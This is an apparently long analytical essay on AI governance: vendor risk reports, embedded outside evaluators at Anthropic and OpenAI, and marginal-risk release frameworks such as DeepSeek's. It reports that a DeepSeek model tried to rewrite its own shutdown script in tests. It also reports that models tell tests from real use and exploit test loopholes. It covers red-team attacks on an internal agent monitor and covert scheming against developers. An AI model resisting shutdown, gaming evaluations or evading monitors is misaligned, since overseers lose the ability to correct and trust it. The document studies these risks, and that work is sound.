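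The company's August 2026 report is 186 pages long. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, it covers misalignment, automated research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons. Its main threat models do not include cyberattacks, a surprising gap given how many frameworks include them.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains admissions that would have been hard to get any other way. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an incident in which AI agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Someone who had downloaded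 the weights couldn't have discovered either problem, because both lay in the company's systems rather than in the model. But the classifier gap also weakens the argument from retained control, because Anthropic had the power to correct the fault for eleven months and didn't know about it.

Readers still have to trust the vendor's choice of words, as the section on automated R&D illustrates. Anthropic has set a threshold where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold therefore determines whether these costly precautions are due.

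In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but still called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement may well have been Anthropic's honest best guess, but it didn't tell readers how close the company was to its own threshold.

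METR, which had read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She said that, on her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed the threshold.

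### Evaluators who need permission

Without outside review, a vendor runs the tests, decides what they mean and chooses which results to publish. Closed vendors respond to this concern by inviting external evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says these assessments help confirm safety claims and guard against blind spots.

But the vendor also controls the evaluators' access. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account (METR, 2026). A vendor can also refuse access. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had worked with the company before. By contrast, METR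 lists its evaluations of open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models as having "no company involvement".

With a company's permission, however, evaluators can get a different kind of access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version. Evaluators inside a company can also test systems that are not part of the model's weights. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise it ran at OpenAI with the research group Redwood Research. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. This kind of work shows how a company supervises its models from day to day, which outsiders cannot learn from open weights.

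Evaluators have also publicly criticised vendors whose cooperation they depend on. METR (2026) said in May that the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey about model use, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

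The terms of a review matter even when the vendor doesn't use its powers. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing, and that none of their conclusions changed during the publication process. This is reassuring about that review, but readers can't know about a review that a company did veto unless the evaluator is free to mention it.

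METR has obtained better terms elsewhere. The companies that participated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the industry-wide publication. METR also accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though vendors do give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A small evaluator that needs continued access still has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it studies.

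### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge that day. Embedded evaluators could observe training and talk to staff instead of receiving a finished model shortly before release. Amodei said these evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them.

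Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said it redacts only confidential information.

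Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, Faculty, had already raised doubts. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic agreed to pay it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess.

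The arrangement Anthropic announced with METR on 15 October comes much closer to the pledge. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what they cover.

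Anthropic is building three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier by reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

In comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects the six-person team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. He welcomes the arrangement but would treat it as a pilot until the team grows with the models' capabilities.

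OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR had proposed a much broader survey.
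- Transluce has about six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't share results about internal-only models with the public.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

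These are useful investigations, but they fall short of Altman's pledge. The agreements are short-term, restrict whom the evaluators can interview and give them no access to Slack, where much of a company's daily discussion takes place. As thezvi observes, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed criticised the terms as a retreat. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI said it had dismissed them for breaking rules on sensitive information, while two of them believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. If the two are right, staff will hesitate to speak openly to the new evaluators. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in late September.

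### How redactions limit outside review

The fullest outside study of a closed vendor so far began before the September pledges. METR spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, using internal test scores, training data and staff interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings. Anthropic's models had been improving on its internal capability index about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and attributed most of it to AI.

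Outsiders could not have reached this result, because it depended partly on three recent models that Anthropic had never released. They also can't fully check it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

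Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying.

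His second reason is strong, because publishing a method for speeding up AI development is unlikely to make it safer. But both reasons justify the same redactions, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic removed a given passage to protect the public or to protect its lead. Only an evaluator who has seen the passage can judge. Embedded evaluators therefore reduce how much the public has to trust a vendor, but the public has to place some trust in the evaluators instead.

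### Who benefits from closed access

Retained control also gives a few companies considerable power. OpenAI decides which European defenders receive its most advanced cyber models, and a hospital or small government that it turns down can't get them another way. Vendors can also keep their best models for themselves. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive. Such self-reports probably exaggerate the benefit, but even a much smaller gain would help a company build its next model sooner, and its customers and competitors can't buy access to the internal model.

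AI vendors are writing many of the rules for their own oversight. Critics quoted by CNBC compare this to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis. Reuters notes that the vendors negotiating over what evaluators may publish are also seeking trillion-dollar stock market valuations, so they have strong financial reasons to avoid a damaging report.

Supporters of closed weights can reply that a careful vendor should choose who gets a dangerous capability, since publishing the model would help attackers as well as defenders. This is a good reason for someone to control access, but it doesn't follow that the vendor alone should decide who may use or inspect the model. A public authority could set the criteria for access and appoint the evaluators while the weights stay on the company's servers. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but bank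 examiners work for a public regulator, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who examines them.

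## The case for deciding each release by its measured risk

The arguments for open weights and for closed weights can both be right, about different models. Publishing the weights of a model that writes good spreadsheets but has little capability in biology allows useful scrutiny and adds almost no risk. But if a model can plan an attack on a hospital's network, publication may permanently give criminals that ability. Supporters of a third position therefore reject any default for frontier models. They want the vendor to measure what each model could help malicious users do, and then decide whether to publish the weights, host the model or withhold it.

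Two Chinese vendors put versions of this position into writing in late 2026. Z.AI did so in its November framework, written with Concordia AI, and DeepSeek did so in its 3 December policy for its own models. Both companies are known for publishing weights, so their willingness to withhold some weights is more persuasive than the same advice from a closed vendor would be.

### What marginal risk compares

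Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible:

*marginal risk = expected harm if the vendor publishes the model − expected harm if it does not*

Expected harm is the probability of each kind of harm multiplied by its severity, summed over all kinds. Without the second term, the baseline, a vendor would have to treat all dangerous information in a model as a danger the model had created, even if the same information was available in any library. Tse and colleagues reason that a model adds little risk if it only repeats abilities people can already get cheaply elsewhere.

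A model's measured risk depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. In a hypothetical experiment, four groups of 100 novices attempt the same simulated cyberattack. Ten succeed with only a search engine, 14 with the strongest model anyone can download, 22 with the best existing hosted model and 24 with the new model. The new model adds 14 successes over the search engine, ten over the downloadable model and only two over the existing hosted model.

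A vendor that wants to publish a model will prefer to compare it with a hosted model, but that comparison is the hardest to defend. The hosted model's vendor can close an attacker's account or repair the model, whereas nobody can take back a download. A fair baseline therefore has to include what the existing tools can do, who can get them, and for how long. Tse and colleagues want vendors to compare a new model with both proprietary models and other existing tools, and report that most current evaluations still don't do this systematically.

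The risk calculation should also count how defenders use the model. If hospitals and software companies use a published model to close more security holes than attackers exploit with it, the marginal risk is negative, meaning that publication makes people safer. Few vendors could show this in advance, because it depends on how quickly defenders adopt the model.

Measuring a model's risk has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers can miss a dangerous ability before release. A vendor can't reverse publication, which is a good reason to wait when the results are unclear. But some doubt always remains, so a vendor that waited for certainty would never publish anything. To avoid keeping its models closed by default, a vendor has to state beforehand what evidence would be enough to publish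 them.

### How small increases add up

Marginal risk works better for judging one release than for judging a long series. According to Tse and colleagues, Bengio's team objects in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small increases in risk can compound into a large one even when each release looks acceptable on its own.

Suppose every vendor refuses to publish a model that would raise the existing risk by more than 5 per cent. Ten models are then released in turn, each raising the risk left by the previous one by 2 per cent. All ten comply with the rule, but together they raise the risk by about 22 per cent (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). If each had raised it by the full 5 per cent, the total increase would have been about 63 per cent, still without any vendor breaking the rule.

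Real risks are harder to quantify than those in the example. Someone who already has one capable model may gain nothing from a second, and defences may improve between releases. But the example shows a flaw in the rule. Each published model becomes part of "what already exists" when the next vendor measures risk, so the baseline rises as the total risk rises.

One remedy is to fix the baseline at a certain date, as OpenAI does when it compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from the tools of 2021. Against a baseline set before the first release, the first two releases in the example add a combined 4 per cent or so, and the third brings the total to 6.1 per cent, which exceeds the limit.

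The third vendor could fairly object that its own model adds only 2 per cent, and that withholding it would not recall the two that others have published. A vendor acting alone needs to know how much harm it can prevent by holding back, and it can measure that against a moving baseline. Vendors need a fixed baseline to see how much risk the releases have created together, and if they never look at that total, the industry has no point at which to stop. Tse and colleagues sensibly advise vendors to review from time to time whether the accumulated growth in capability should change their thresholds, but this asks each vendor to monitor a total that its competitors also raise.

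### Four dimensions and three zones

Tse and colleagues confine their framework to open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match the frontier, to spare the makers of ordinary models the same burden. For the models it covers, they weigh four things together:

- **Deployment environment** means where people run the model and under what oversight. A hosted vendor can enforce the same settings for every customer. After a download, one copy may run in a hospital and another on a private server that nobody supervises.
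- **Threat source** means whoever or whatever could trigger the harm, including accidents and the model's own faults. Among people, Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the vendor's.
- **Enabling capability** means what the model can do without its safeguards. For open weights, testers should measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by retraining it.
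- **Societal resilience** means a society's capacity to withstand the harm and recover. Where companies that make DNA to order must check for dangerous sequences, for example, a would-be attacker has a harder time using what a model teaches.

The danger a release creates depends on the environment, the threat sources and the capability. A release crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds what society can absorb, which depends on society's resilience. Tse and colleagues ask for one overall judgement, without a separate threshold for each dimension.

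Tse and colleagues accept that the same model may be safe enough for one society and too dangerous for another. That is reasonable for a hosted service, which a vendor can offer in some countries and not in others. But a published model reaches every country at once, and a computer worm or an epidemic that starts in a poorly defended country can spread to a well-defended one. A cautious vendor would have to consider the least prepared society its model could reach, but Tse and colleagues don't settle which society vendors should use to judge the risk.

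The framework sets lower capability thresholds for open weights because of the environment and the threat sources. A hosted vendor can tolerate some dangerous ability in a model because identity checks and filters restrict attackers' access to it. An open release reaches all four kinds of user at once, and the vendor can't exclude any of them. Not every attacker needs the skill to tamper with the model, because a professional team can strip out the safeguards once and post the altered version for ordinary users to download.

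Suppose a vendor scores models from 0 to 100 on how much they help with writing malware, and hosts models that score up to 70. It might set the limit for published weights at 50. It could then host a model that scored 60, but could not publish the weights on Hugging Face.

These numbers are invented, because Tse and colleagues give none, and that makes their advice harder to apply. They apply the lower threshold to the model's ability as released. But a vendor that also follows their advice to test a retrained version has already made part of the correction, since retraining raises the score. Without numbers, a vendor could count the danger of tampering twice, or use the ambiguity to choose the more convenient limit. Tse and colleagues also allow the thresholds to rise later if the people who use and study open models get better at finding threats.

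Under the framework's release rule, an overall judgement of green leads to full publication, yellow to restricted or staged release, and red to suspension. A model belongs in the green zone only if its risk would stay broadly acceptable after someone removed the safeguards or retrained it for harm. In the yellow zone, the vendor can also rely on precautions taken by sites such as Hugging Face.

Yellow-zone decisions are the hardest because the vendor has to estimate how long the model's trained refusals will last once other people have the model. Errors are also hard to correct. If new evidence moves a published model from green to red, the vendor can no longer suspend access to it, and hosting sites and defenders have to deal with the copies.

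The framework covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this danger worse. Concordia AI's own testing gives some reason to reconsider that view. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that DeepSeek commissioned Concordia to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 and that Concordia published the results on 25 November. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), Concordia found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 per cent of the time with them. People who download a model don't get those filters. The difference suggests that a hosting company can suppress some behaviour of this kind, although interfering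 with a script during a test falls far short of escaping human control.

### What a staged release can test

In a staged release, a vendor widens access to a model gradually and checks the results at each stage. This gives it several chances to reconsider before the one step it can't undo. Each stage can also reveal something the previous one could not. Outside security specialists try attacks the vendor's staff may not have thought of, and a hosted service shows what thousands of ordinary users attempt. Defenders with early access can look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the model.

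Tse and colleagues present Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 as the practical example, but the account comes from Z.AI itself, which co-wrote the framework. The cited source is a statement Z.AI posted on X on 14 August 2026. The account gives the order of the steps, from vetted security partners to published weights, and a general reason for them. It leaves out what the partners found, whether Z.AI changed the model as a result, and what finding would have kept the weights private. Those details matter because a staged release protects people only if a bad result at one stage can stop the next, and otherwise just delays publication.

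The early stages also miss the most important danger of the last one, which is what an attacker could do with the weights. People who use an API get the model with its filters in place and can't retrain it freely, so months without an incident on a hosted service are weak evidence about that danger. Tse and colleagues make two recommendations that would help. Before release, the vendor should simulate tampering, for example by retraining the model on harmful material, and should give auditors full access to the weights. It should also repeat the relevant tests whenever something important changes, including the form of release. A vendor that moves a model from an API to a public download would therefore need new test results even if the model itself is unchanged.

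### DeepSeek's separate decision on weights

Under its policy, which it published as a 12-page summary on its website, DeepSeek assesses the risk of each release channel separately. According to the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026), approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website or API does not authorise the company to publish the weights.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. According to 赵's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026), DeepSeek's staff must assess, for each area, what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the precautions available on the chosen channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

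A model's abilities can differ from its tendencies. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the example of a model that can deceive people but does not tend to. The lack of that tendency offers some reassurance when the model runs on a hosted service, but less when it can be downloaded, because users can then try to train it to deceive.

Before publishing a model, DeepSeek repeats the tests with the service's filters switched off, because a downloaded copy runs without them. This is a clear improvement on testing only the public chatbot. But as 刘 and Exame describe it, the test removes only the protections around the model and leaves in place the refusals trained into it. An attacker can remove those too by retraining the model, so Tse and colleagues want vendors to simulate tampering as well.

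DeepSeek then assigns the model a level in each area by comparing it with the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading closed models available through an API. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describe the levels as follows.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
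|---|---|---|
| **L1** | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
| **L2** | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict precautions, tests without the service's filters, and approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers releasing the model in stages |
| **L3** | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that confirms a safety margin, a written internal record of that margin, and the committee's approval |

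A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy refers to the red-line categories in the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The safety margin is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains after all precautions. For published weights, only precautions that remain with the model should count towards the margin.

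If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek may pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability rather than abandon the model, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026) reports that two other Chinese vendors, Alibaba and Tencent, have already released advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks.

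### One model at three levels

To illustrate the levels, suppose DeepSeek tests an invented model in the four areas and scores each from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more dangerous abilities. The real policy relies on expert judgement and sets no such scores.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattacks** | 60 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
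| **Chemical and biological threats** | 50 | 75 | 58 | L2 |
| **Harmful manipulation** | 65 | 70 | 61 | L1 |
| **Loss of control** | 40 | 55 | 40 | L2 |

The model scores about 60 on average, well below the leading closed models' average of 70. DeepSeek ignores general rankings when it assigns levels, because a model that trails overall can still lead in one dangerous skill. Here a single L3 result is enough to trigger the strictest conditions for publishing the weights.

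DeepSeek could still offer the model through its API if filters and account monitoring kept the risk of cyberattacks acceptable. To publish the weights, it would need a red-line analysis for cyberattacks. Suppose the experts put the red line at the equivalent of 95, and the model reaches 90 with no filters and after an attacker's best efforts at retraining. The committee would then have to decide whether a five-point margin is enough, given that the tests may have missed something. If not, DeepSeek could try to remove the model's hacking skills and test it again. It would also have to satisfy the L2 conditions for chemical and biological threats and for loss of control, where the model only matches the strongest downloadable model.

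### Danger and relative position

These levels rank a model against its competitors rather than measure how dangerous it is. If every existing model is nearly useless for making chemical weapons, a new model that is slightly more useful reaches L3, even though it could help nobody make them. This mistake does DeepSeek little harm, because the red-line analysis will show a wide margin and the company can go ahead.

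The opposite mistake is more serious. If the strongest open-weight model already gives dangerous help with malware, a slightly weaker model counts as L1, and DeepSeek can publish it without the red-line analysis that a higher level would require. The marginal risk is often small, since anyone who wants such help can already download the stronger model. But it is not small if the weaker model is much easier to run, because a model that runs on a laptop could reach many people who lack the hardware for the stronger one.

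A model's level can also fall without any change to the model. Suppose DeepSeek withholds the invented model because it scores 82 for cyberattacks. Six months later, an American company launches a hosted model that scores 90. DeepSeek's model is then below the closed frontier, so it drops to L2, and DeepSeek no longer has to document a safety margin. If another vendor then publishes weights that score 85, DeepSeek's model drops to L1.

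The fall to L1 makes some sense, because attackers can now download something better. The fall from L3 to L2 is harder to justify. The American company's model is hosted, so attackers can't keep and retrain a copy of it, but its launch has still loosened the conditions on which DeepSeek may publish a model they can keep and retrain. The faster closed vendors advance, the more dangerous a model DeepSeek can release without recording a margin.

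Tse and colleagues also tie the depth of testing to the closed frontier. They recommend the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for an open model that surpasses the leading closed ones, standard tests for one that equals them, and lighter measures for one well below. This is a reasonable way to divide limited effort, because people have had time to learn what older and weaker models can do, while a model that leads in some dangerous skill may do things nobody has yet seen. A model's rank is useful for deciding when to look closely, provided that a separate standard sets how much danger is acceptable. The red lines in DeepSeek's policy set that limit, and the company could close much of the gap by also doing the red-line analysis at L1 whenever the reference model itself comes near a line.

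Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, relied less on how a model ranked against its rivals, and trailing them did not by itself put a model in a lower risk category. Meta described catastrophic scenarios involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and assessed how much a model would help someone carry one out. If a model would help significantly, Meta classed it as high risk and would not release it until precautions had reduced the risk to moderate. If a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, Meta classed it as critical and would stop developing it. Meta could release moderate-risk models, including as open weights.

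Even so, the word "uniquely" means that the baseline still moves for the highest risk category. Once one company has released a model that makes a catastrophe possible, no later model can be unique in doing so. A vendor that applied the test literally might keep developing a model it would have abandoned a year earlier. Meta's lower category offered some protection, since a model that gave significant help would still have counted as high risk.

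### Who judges the margin

Meta, Z.AI and DeepSeek are each responsible for applying these tests to their own models. Each vendor chooses the baseline and decides whether the margin is wide enough. DeepSeek may keep the record of that decision internal, and ChinaTechNews notes that it doesn't commit to publishing its full analyses of safety margins. Actualno quotes the company as saying that its red lines are based mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is only beginning.

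There are respectable reasons for this. Nobody has a reliable scale for a danger such as mass manipulation, so a numerical limit could seem more precise than it is. A detailed account of how close a model comes to helping with a chemical weapon might also help someone close the gap. But without the numbers or the reasoning, outsiders can't tell how wide the safety margin is.

DeepSeek keeps the staff who evaluate a model separate from those who manage its release, and it has an ethics committee of at least seven members. However, the members come from the company's own management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, so several of the people who approve a release may work for the teams that want it. Yicai Global reports that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary, which leaves the company to decide when they are needed.

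Secrecy about the margin could hide two opposite errors. A vendor under pressure from competitors might call a thin margin sufficient and publish. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly enforce their own safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests. But a vendor could also withhold a safe model to sell access to it. Liang Wenfeng's case for openness depends partly on openness not costing DeepSeek revenue. If it began to, an L3 finding would give DeepSeek a respectable reason to keep its best model on its own paid service. Inc. Russia expects that corporate customers would then depend more on DeepSeek's cloud, although those who need to keep data on their own machines could switch to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot AI. If the analysis stayed private, customers couldn't tell whether DeepSeek had acted from caution or for profit.

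DeepSeek will tell outsiders more about its risk evaluations than it used to. Its earlier evaluations of frontier risks were internal, as SCMP's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* reported in 2025. Under the new policy, ChinaTechNews says, the model card for each future release must state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it decided to publish. Because the levels are pegged to other companies' models that are available to everyone, a researcher can run those models alongside a new DeepSeek download and check whether it belonged at L1. No comparable test exists for an undisclosed margin. But if the researcher finds that DeepSeek chose the wrong level, the weights will already be in circulation.

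An evaluator who saw the analysis before release could catch the error in time. DeepSeek took a step toward this by commissioning Concordia AI, but the arrangement is not fully independent, because DeepSeek chose the evaluator and Concordia helped write the framework to which DeepSeek's red lines refer. If that framework omits a danger, Concordia's testers may well overlook it too.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), published by the European think tank CFG, also rejects the choice between open and closed, and favours tiered release. Unlike a company policy, its recommendations are for evaluators, standard-setters and policymakers as well as developers, and it calls for investment in technical safeguards and in society's preparedness. These other bodies could make the judgements that the vendor is least suited to make. A standard-setter could choose the reference models and set the baseline date,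 and an evaluator could examine the margin confidentially and publish a verdict. Either could keep a running total of the risk from all vendors' releases, which no single vendor has the information or incentive to do.

DeepSeek could start without them. Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* reports that the company will review its policy at least once a year. At each review, it could name the reference models it used, list the models whose level has fallen since the previous year, and state whether those models have changed or only the competition has.

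## Whether vendors keep voluntary commitments

DeepSeek reviews its risk policy every year, and each review is also a chance to relax it. Most safety promises by AI vendors have this weakness, because the company chose the promise, judges its own compliance and can rewrite the text. Supporters of binding duties therefore expect companies to keep such promises only while doing so is easy.

### Why a promise might need the force of law

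Suppose a vendor has pledged to test whether each of its models can help with biological weapons. If the tests take a week and the model passes, the vendor loses almost nothing by keeping the pledge. But suppose the model fails and needs four months of repairs when a competitor is about to launch. The vendor then has to weigh four months of lost sales against the consequences of releasing the model anyway. Without a legal penalty, the main consequence is damage to its reputation, which happens only if somebody notices.

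A measurable test would let people agree on whether a vendor had broken a commitment, an outside checker could detect the breach, and a penalty would discourage it. Without any of these, the vendor can reinterpret or withdraw the commitment just when it would have made a difference.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways voluntary measures fail. A company can refuse to sign, sign and do nothing, carry out only part of the promise, or act in ways nobody can verify. Meanwhile, the public may believe the company has dealt with the problem. Even a well-meaning company may fall short if its suppliers also need to change, because a voluntary measure puts little pressure on them.

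Defenders of voluntary measures reply that companies can adopt and revise them faster than a legislature can pass a law. Companies can also try different ways of meeting a commitment, focus on something other than avoiding lawsuits, and follow one approach across countries with different legal systems. This flexibility is useful while nobody is sure which tests work. A law that prescribed the tests used in 2023 might now require companies to run obsolete ones.

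Voluntary commitments can also become the basis for later laws. The European Union and California have both based legal requirements on safety frameworks, which companies first wrote voluntarily. On this view, a voluntary commitment is a way to test a rule before making it law, and the two sides disagree mainly about how long the test should last.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence yet on whether binding rules work better, because most AI policies, binding or voluntary, are too recent. Laws can also be weak. Stelling and colleagues note that California's statute caps fines at $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Such a fine could easily cost a large vendor less than delaying a launch.

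### The White House and Seoul commitments

AI companies made their first major promises to a government in 2023, when the Biden administration obtained eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. Seven companies signed in July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The commitments ran to three pages and didn't say how much action would be enough. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company that never caught up with GPT-4 would have had no models covered. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive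 order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 had more international signatories. The original sixteen included G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France and Zhipu AI from China. The commitments aimed to improve risk management, increase accountability and provide enough transparency for outsiders. Each company was to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues also cite the Seoul text for the principle that a company should pause development or release if it cannot put sufficient controls in place.

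A promise to publish a framework is unusually easy to check. Stelling's team found that twelve companies had published one and named six that had promised to but hadn't: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Those six are a third of the companies on the two lists. IBM and Samsung, which also signed at Seoul, appear on neither.

Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) signed the Seoul commitments but did not publish its framework, written with Concordia AI, until November 2026, two and a half years after the summit. DeepSeek never signed the commitments but published a policy a month later.

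### What the White House signatories could show

Wang and colleagues tested the 2023 commitments by splitting them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. Two researchers independently judged each of 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (75.6 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The study used only material that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis.

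The average company scored 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 per cent. Scores also varied greatly between commitments.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Weight security:** protect unreleased weights from theft and leaks | 23% |
| **Third-party reporting:** reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| **Red-teaming:** attack their own models to find dangers, with outside help | 35% |
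| **Society's challenges:** support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and educate the public | 35% |
| **Information sharing:** tell governments and other companies about risks | 53% |
| **Research on societal risks:** study harms such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| **Public reporting:** publish models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| **Provenance:** help people recognise AI-made images and audio | 92% |

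The paper's summary gives 17 per cent for weight security, while the results section gives 22.9 per cent. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the score table but appears in the text among the companies that scored zero. Weight security is the weakest area by either figure.

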